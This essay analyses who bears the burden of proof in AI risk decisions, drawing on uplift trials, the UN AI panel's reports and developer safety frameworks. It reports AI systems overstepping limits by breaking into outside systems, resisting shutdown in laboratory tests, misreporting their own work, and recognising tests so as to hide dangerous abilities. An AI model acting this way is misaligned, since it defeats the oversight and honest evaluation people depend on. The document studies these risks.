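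Critics who must also show that a model adds risk need large studies. Researchers measure this marginal risk with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have, say, only the internet. Suppose 50 novices attempt a task in each group, and 5 succeed with the internet alone while 10 succeed with the model. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. A critic could not use this result to show added risk, because the interval includes zero, and a developer could not use it to rule out an increase of more than 10 points, because the interval extends well above 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20%, a study would need about 200 people in each group. The early uplift studies in biology mostly found no significant effect, but Bengio and colleagues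 note that the samples were small, so these studies have the same weakness as the dioxin study.

Marginal risk is also hard to estimate for reasons that a larger sample would not fix. The effect of a release depends on who downloads the model, what they do to it and what defences exist by then, none of which is known at the time of the decision.

A further objection is that each release may look acceptable beside the one before while the total risk rises substantially. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. After 15 releases that each add 5%, the risk has more than doubled (1.05^15 is about 2.08), and no developer has broken the rule. A rule that capped total risk at 25% above a fixed starting point would have stopped the fifth release, even though it added no larger a percentage than the first.

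Open-weight models make this worse, since nobody can recall them. When one company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, that ability permanently becomes part of the existing technology. The next company can then truthfully say that its similar model adds very little, so the whole burden falls on the first company. Closed models benefit too, because the best open-weight models were only about a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. A company whose closed model failed a marginal test could therefore expect an easier test a year later without having changed anything.

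The baseline matters more for some of the three risks than for others. Fraudsters and would-be poisoners had tools long before AI, so an assessor can reasonably ask how much a model adds to them. Loss of control has no equivalent in older technology. The marginal risk from the first system capable of it would be the whole risk, so the comparison would not help its developer argue that the system adds little. It would help the developer of the second such system, unless the assessor had fixed the baseline at a date before the first.

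## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and its first report

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs a newer body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its founding text has no equivalent of the written rules that let the chair of the first two International AI Safety Reports settle any dispute the advisers couldn't.

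Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. The members elect their co-chairs, but the resolution does not cover voting, what counts as consensus, or how a member could record a dissent.

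In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the gap arose because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution out of expediency. The equivalent UN-linked bodies on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules. The European Union avoided the problem for its own panel of AI experts. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires that panel to adopt rules of procedure, including voting rules, by simple majority.

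The UN panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", but the resolution asks only for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research. The panel therefore took on a duty to report disagreement but had no procedure for doing so.

### A broad consensus of unknown size

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its *Preliminary Report*, in a disclaimer at the front, as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is "expected to endorse every single point". It calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". It does not define "broad", which could cover a split of 39 to 1 or 27 to 13. The report has no section for differing views and no vote counts.

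Ressa described the text differently at the launch, calling it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript. Either some of the 40 members reject parts of the text or the disclaimer is a formality, and readers cannot find out which.

She also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. In effect, the standard of proof rises with disagreement, and the panel presumably softens or omits findings that fall short. The five imaginary panel members, who estimated the probability of danger at 3%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, can all agree that it is at least 3%, so the least worried member determines the minimum they report. A government that wants to act if the probability is above 5% would not learn that four of the five members think it is.

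The same procedure would hold back reassuring statements, because the most worried member would have to accept them too. Leaving out contested statements of both kinds still helps developers more than their critics, because a reader who follows a proof-of-harm rule treats a missing warning as permission to carry on.

### Disagreement in the chapters

The report has seven chapters of findings by domain and one on gaps in the evidence. It attributes the disagreements it describes to outside researchers, never to members of the panel. On elections, for example, it notes that some experts associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference and that others contest this.

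The economics chapter is the most informative about disagreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites forecasts that range from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It then uses a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters to show that most of the disagreement is between people who assume the same progress in AI but differ on how labour markets will absorb it.

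At the launch, Bengio gave nearly the opposite explanation from the chapter's, saying that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different expectations of how AI will develop in the coming years. He may have had other economists in mind, but nothing in the report indicates that he doubts the chapter's explanation.

The chapter on gaps lists seven examples of areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is the use of AI by non-state actors to make chemical or biological weapons. The panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Describing this as a gap could hide a disagreement among the panel's members. If half of them thought the evidence on biology was already alarming and half thought it was weak, "poorly understood" would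 still describe the panel's position accurately.

Loss of control is not among the seven, but they are only examples. The panel calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem and presents the lack of assurance as a finding in itself.

### "No scientific guarantees"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is the sentence in the report that bears most directly on the burden of proof. An agent here is a system that can plan and act towards goals with whatever tools it has.

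This statement concerns what nobody has shown to be safe, and it implies an extreme standard, because no number of successful tests can show that a failure rate is zero. Nobody could guarantee that a new drug or a human employee will never fail either. Taken alone, the statement would be true whether systems almost never disobey or usually do.

The panel adds in the same sentence that evidence is accumulating that agents already violate instructions in some cases, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Someone who follows a proof-of-harm rule would have to take this seriously, because it is evidence of misbehaviour rather than an absence of evidence. It does not establish how often agents disobey outside the laboratory or how much damage results.

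Five months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had stated that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Bengio chaired that report too, but its statement sounds reassuring, while the UN panel's sounds alarming.

| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a present system escape everyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it? | Will an agent do as it is told? |
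| Answer | No, it lacks the capabilities | Nobody can guarantee it |
| Evidence up to | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| Standard of proof | Good evidence of inability | A guarantee |

Both statements can be true, because an agent may ignore an instruction and still be unable to evade the people who then switch it off. The two reports also largely agree where they address each other's questions. The February report acknowledges that robust assurances of good behaviour do not yet exist. The July report does not claim that present systems could permanently escape control, but it warns that the risk grows as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the UN panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma.

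The February claim also relied on evidence about five months older than the UN panel's. It rested partly on models being limited to software tasks of up to about two and a half hours. The UN panel cites a study in which that limit doubled every four to seven months, which would have raised it to between four and six hours over those five months. This weakens the February claim but doesn't refute it, since loss of control would also require many other abilities.

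Burden of proof explains the remaining difference, which is mostly one of wording. In February, the International AI Safety Report could truthfully have said that there was no guarantee that current systems lacked the capabilities, because some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. In July, the UN panel could have said only that agents sometimes violate instructions. The International AI Safety Report accepted good evidence of inability as sufficient, whereas the UN panel reported that the evidence of obedience fell short of certainty. The burden therefore explains much of why one sentence reads as a clearance and the other as a warning, but little of the difference between the reports' factual claims.

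### The first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an advance unedited version of a thematic brief. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned about the combination of an agent with the wrong goal, enough ability to act on that goal, and surroundings that do not prevent it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. After the incident, anyone repeating the February statement would need new evidence.

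The definition of loss of control had also changed. The September brief uses the term whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The February definition also required that nobody have a clear way of regaining control. People halted the Hugging Face incident, so it does not meet the February definition. It might meet the September one, depending on how reliably they could have halted it.

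The panel finds that stopping this incident is no assurance that humans can reliably control agents. Statistics support this finding because one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails up to 95% of the time.

The panel is more even-handed about the future. Its brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will stay controllable, so it offers no proof of either harm or safety.

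### Criticism of the panel

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. They expected forty experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and thought much of the panel's value lay in showing those disagreements. They asked the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including how it handles minority positions and how much agreement counts as consensus. They also wanted it to present competing views with the basis for each, and to state its confidence in each in calibrated language.

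They misquote the disclaimer as saying that no member "endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 objected to something. But they are correct in their main complaint that the report gives no threshold and no minority view.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. But the panel's own claims about capabilities rely heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them, and it does not explain how it corrects for this.

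Tucker and colleagues are more broadly concerned about the panel's independence. The report names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. It also contains no declarations of members' interests, and the resolution requires disclosure but not publication. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture, but in effect they hold the panel to a proof-of-safety rule, under which it has to show that it is independent.

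In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The acknowledgement does not establish that a donor changed any finding. The panel's published safeguards mostly address direct control over its work. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, but a financial tie can influence someone who has received no instructions.

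*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) also objects that the September brief treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of model alignment, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. The criticism is only partly fair, because the press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the panel then says a more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

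The diagnosis affects who has to prove what. If the company was careless, a claimant can use ordinary liability law and ask what precautions it took. If the cause is an unsolved scientific problem, the company can reply that nobody knew how to prevent it. Under a proof-of-safety rule, that reply would count against the company as a reason not to run such agents.

### The case for working this way

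The panel's best defence is that it worked quickly. It first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day plenary, and wrote the report in about a month and a half. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a full assessment cycle takes six to seven years for the climate panel and three for the biodiversity panel. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, so a report that took that long would describe systems that nobody used any more. The panel also called its text preliminary and committed to revising it.

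The panel's independence from governments is another advantage. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel, but richer countries opposed any. At the launch, Bengio argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, and pointed to the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries, which governments approve line by line. The UN panel's members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, and no government had to sign the report. A warning that all the members could accept is harder to dismiss as alarmism or one country's agenda.

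These are good reasons for a short process, but they don't explain the missing rules. The UK Government's written procedure for the International AI Safety Report was brief and allowed named dissents, and the interim report still came out six months after the Bletchley summit. Stating a threshold for consensus would take one sentence. A preliminary text arguably needs recorded dissent more than a final one, because dissents show which passages to revisit. Keeping governments out also doesn't stop the members from voting.

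### The Oxford proposal

The panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure since July. It could still do so before its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the resolution, offers one detailed model. It recommended two-thirds votes and footnotes of dissent, though mainly for governments.

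In their design, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report and a council of 40 member states would approve it. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, agreed to change it, so governments that objected to a finding would carry the burden of persuading the others. Any state could add a dissenting footnote. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus. If that failed, approval would take a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block the report.

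The footnotes would be of limited use because a government may object to a finding that is merely inconvenient, and readers would have to work out whether each note was about science or politics. Twenty-seven governments could also rewrite a sound conclusion. The actual panel avoids both problems because the General Assembly created no council of states.

Morse and colleagues proposed that the experts reach consensus on the annual report and follow a norm of including all credible positions. This is almost the reverse of Ressa's "minimum we all agree on". The five imaginary members would report a range of 3% to 70%, whereas Ressa's minimum would give only "at least 3%". Someone would still have to decide which positions were credible, and the report would omit a dissenter's view if the other members judged it not credible.

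The panel could also apply the two-thirds rule to its own 40 members, though Morse and colleagues did not propose this. Each sentence would need 27 votes, and up to 13 members could attach a signed note. Readers of the sentence about scientific guarantees would then know whether any members objected, and whether they thought it too alarming or too mild.

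## AI companies judging whether their own models are safe to release

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel can stop a company from releasing its own model. The company makes that decision, usually under a safety framework, a document that names the dangers it will test for and the precautions it will take. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

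A framework is a set of conditional promises. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping beginners make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for how much of it would be too much. It then tests each new model, often with harmless stand-ins for the real task. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add certain safeguards.

Who bears the burden of proof depends on what a company's framework requires when test results are unclear. Anthropic's 2025 framework required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. This was a proof-of-safety rule, because the company had to show that a model could do without the safeguards. The phrase "sufficiently far" let Anthropic judge for itself how strong that proof had to be.

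The final decision usually rests with very few people. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors, usually learn of the decision afterwards. Specialists who disagree can include their objections in the internal feedback sent to all of these people, but they cannot block a release. At OpenAI in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided.

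### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used for any earlier release. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold for these protections as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

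The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the small trial that provided the main numerical evidence. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the model, the internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Opus 4 had multiplied the score by 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the most it would accept without ASL-3 protections.

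The best estimate put the model under the limit. But given the stated margin of error in each average, the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without ASL-3, had a multiple of 1.70.

The other evidence was also mixed. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Testers saw substantially more risk in some steps of acquiring a weapon, but The Stack reports that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

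A proof-of-harm rule would have left Opus 4 under the older ASL-2 protections. The trial showed that the model helped people write better plans, but not that the help exceeded Anthropic's limit, and a plan is still far from a weapon. Under the company's actual rule, the same results meant that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", so it applied the standard. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked exactly how the company had reached that conclusion from its tests.

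The unclear test results supported a decision that Anthropic had largely made already. After its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company resolved to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start learning from their faults.

Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 precautionary and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model did not need them. It determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, because the margin was wide enough to rule that out. Anthropic therefore met the burden of proof for ruling out ASL-4 but not for ruling out ASL-3. Its July 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections for models that cross the equivalent threshold.

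### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had chosen to treat the launch as High.

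| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | No better than earlier models | Above the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on repairing faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs |
| Questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | Between two expert scores | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) |
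| Ten hard questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 correct | OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Designing new biological threats | No significant help beyond existing resources | Outside experts' judgment |

OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Undergraduates would still need laboratory skills, and the system gave wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. The threshold concerns novices, so it does not cover the graduate students and researchers in the experts' strongest finding.

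On this evidence, a rule requiring proof of harm would have kept the model below High, at least if the standard was "definitive evidence". Under a weaker standard, such as "more likely than not", the result is less clear, because the experts also warned that the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

One reason OpenAI gave for caution was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and the new one was slightly better. It argued that increases that might look minor in isolation could together carry a model over the threshold, which bears on the problem of creeping baselines. OpenAI treated the threshold as already crossed, so it did not have to identify which increase crossed it.

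Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", though he could not say for sure that it would enable a novice. The precaution then became routine. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about definitive evidence when it rated GPT-5 High. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that by December 2025 the company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, this time in cybersecurity.

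### Why unclear results led to filters and not to a delay

Both companies added safeguards instead of withholding the model. The two remedies differ greatly in cost, and some invented numbers show why that matters.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent half of the harm. Withholding the model costs 40 units and prevents all of it. The expected costs are:

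- release without safeguards: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- release with safeguards: 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11
- withhold: 40

With these figures, safeguards are worth adding once the chance of danger exceeds 2%, but withholding the model is the best choice only above 78%. The company can therefore consistently require strong proof of safety before it leaves out the safeguards and strong proof of danger before it withholds the model.

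The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, withholding would become the best choice at 43%. A company that responds to "cannot rule out" by adding filters therefore also has the burden of showing that the filters work.

Anthropic offered a fair amount of evidence for its safeguards. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. The company paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the classifiers. They found a small number that might work, and Anthropic reported that it had identified effective fixes. It wrote that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect, but concluded that the measures met its own requirement to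 be robust against persistent attempts at misuse.

Outsiders had more trouble checking OpenAI. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's commentary on the launch, complains that the company did not say whether it had implemented the security controls that a High rating requires. The critic adds that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim of compliance.

### How a safety case works

A company that has to show safety needs a way to set out its argument. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, proposed borrowing the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 contains an argument of this kind about Claude Opus 4.6, and it shows the steps:

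1. State the claim and its scope. The claim is that there is a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development.
2. Describe how the harm could come about. If AI could do the work of top research teams, progress in weapons or in AI itself might outrun anyone's ability to respond.
3. Find a point at which the path breaks. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company.
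4. Fill the gaps. The argument covers all fields of research, but Anthropic had looked only at AI research. It needed the further claim that automation there would be an early sign of automation elsewhere.
5. Supply the evidence for each claim.
6. Give the whole argument to somebody who will try to break it.

The third step is an inability argument, which claims that the model is not capable of doing the dangerous thing. This is the simplest kind of safety case because the developer does not have to show that the filters hold or that the model has good intentions. Imprecise tests are also good enough if the model falls far short of the dangerous capability.

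Inability arguments weaken as models improve, partly because the tests become less informative. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and a test that a model passes easily cannot show what the model is unable to do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that month that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like".

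A model's failure in a test is also weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than it may seem. OpenAI cautions in its system card that its results are a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or different tools could bring out abilities that the testers missed. Testers who don't try hard enough will wrongly conclude that a model can't do something. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. It judged the resulting risk to be low.

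In its current policy, Anthropic expects that it will eventually have to show more than a model's inability to cause harm. The case that a model won't sabotage its developer's work may at first be "relatively simple" and rest on what the model can't do. Later it is likely to need monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. That evidence is much harder to collect, because a tendency may appear only in circumstances that nobody tested. At the highest threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the assessment, and under the policy analysts should consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

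### What happens when a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use. A short calculation shows that this can badly weaken a proof of safety.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that a model has a dangerous ability. The test reveals the ability in 95% of the models that have it and never in models that lack it. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

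(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%,

which is comfortably below a threshold of 5%. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models would recognise the test and hide the ability. A dangerous model then passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the same clean result leaves the assessor at

(0.2 × 0.525) / (0.2 × 0.525 + 0.8) ≈ 11.6%.

More tests of the same kind hardly help, because a model that hid the ability once will hide it again. The probability that the model has the ability never falls below 11.1%, however many tests the assessor runs. A clean record that would otherwise have met the burden of showing safety therefore no longer does. The assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test the model cannot recognise or an inspection of its internal workings.

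When a model can recognize that it is being tested, its safety becomes harder to prove. Proof of a dangerous ability is less affected, because a model that writes a working attack during a test is able to write one whether or not it recognized the test. A developer would benefit from this recognition under a rule that requires proof of harm, since its models would produce fewer alarming results.

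### Anthropic rewrites its policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a new version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer whose models cross a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

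The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's burden of proof now depends partly on its competition. The company promises to require a strong argument for safety, and to delay as needed, if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Outside such cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. A failure to show safety used to require a pause, but now two executives decide what to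 do and the company publishes the reasons.

The policy allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little to the risks other companies already create. Two developers could each justify continuing by making this argument about the other. To provide some protection against this, the policy requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role in a decision. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to existing risks.

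The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, which is a partial defence. But a proof-of-safety rule matters most when it is hard to follow, and if the company can rewrite it as that point approaches, the rule gives outsiders less assurance than its original wording suggested.

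### A reviewer's disagreement in print

The new policy does more than the UN panel's rules to record disagreement, because it requires an outside reviewer to state whether it disagrees with any of the Risk Report's key claims, and why. The review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and also leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand a review, but according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

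Anthropic had nonetheless asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review the February edition's argument about automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even a unanimous "unlikely" could not have satisfied a rule that requires 95% assurance.

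Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not those who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that. METR's complaint about this was specific enough for Anthropic to act on, and METR expected the company to correct the sentence.

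METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that assumes the correction, grades each claim separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
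| The risk of catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| This would hold even if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI might speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. For example, humans could still choose what to study while AI systems ran every experiment.

In a vote, METR would have counted as agreeing. Readers learn much more from the graded form: the conclusion is probably right, the document does not establish it, and a better survey would help. They learn less from the footnotes of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's disclaimer.

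METR based its agreement that the risk was very low on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. The second reason is a proof-of-harm argument, and the evidence for it came from releasing the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the Risk Report alone. Its review appeared in May, about three months after the model went on sale, so it could inform readers and later decisions but not the release.

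Under the pilot arrangement, Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's entire review. It did not use the veto and made no redactions. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so the public could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants to limit such rights to removing sensitive information. In its policy, Anthropic already promises to restrict future reviewers only for confidentiality.

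OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent attributes test findings to named outside organisations but uses "we" for the company's decision. Readers can see that the experts' findings supported different conclusions, but not whether anyone inside the company opposed the High rating or thought it too lenient.

Alternatively, the outsider can write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. A reviewer of a safety case mostly examines the threats the developer chose to discuss, while an independent assessor can start from others. The assessor still depends on the developer for access.

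### The incidents of 2026 and a cancelled release

The earlier decisions were made without proof of misbehaviour, but that proof emerged in the summer of 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research systems, began rewriting its framework and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Testing a model just before release does not protect against damage it causes during the tests, and the pause moved the burden of proof to an earlier stage.

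*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

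These cases reverse the usual worry about test recognition, because a model may behave worse when it believes it is in a test. A bad result in a simulation therefore does not necessarily predict bad conduct elsewhere. Anthropic was not persuaded by the defence that the models thought nothing was real. This was reasonable, since the intrusions were real and the models had evidence of it.

Establishing that the intrusions happened did not require ruling anything out, and the burden of proof shifted to the explanation for them. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This is a developer's claim that something was absent from its own models' behavior, and outsiders would need the full logs to test it.

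In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more inclined to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely.

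OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). That wording suits a proof-of-safety rule, under which a model must be shown to be safe before release. But the evidence would also have counted heavily under a proof-of-harm rule, because the tests had found actual deception and overreach. The Astra decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model merely because it could not prove the model safe. In 2025, a model was released with filters after tests could not rule out a danger.

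There was also no easy remedy. A filter can block answers about viruses, but it is less useful against an agent that misreports its own work, because the people checking the agent rely partly on those reports. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### The company as judge in its own case

A company that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, judges the results and profits from a favourable verdict. The threshold formula shows how this can affect its decision. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad for society as stopping a safe one, so a model should be stopped if the chance of danger exceeds 5%. The company bears the whole loss from stopping a safe model, in lost sales, but perhaps only a tenth of the harm from releasing a dangerous one.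 For the company, releasing a dangerous model is then only 1.9 times as bad as stopping a safe one, and its threshold rises to 1 / 2.9, or about 34%. At a 20% chance of danger, a company that considered only its own losses would release a model that society would want stopped, even if it assessed the risk honestly and competently.

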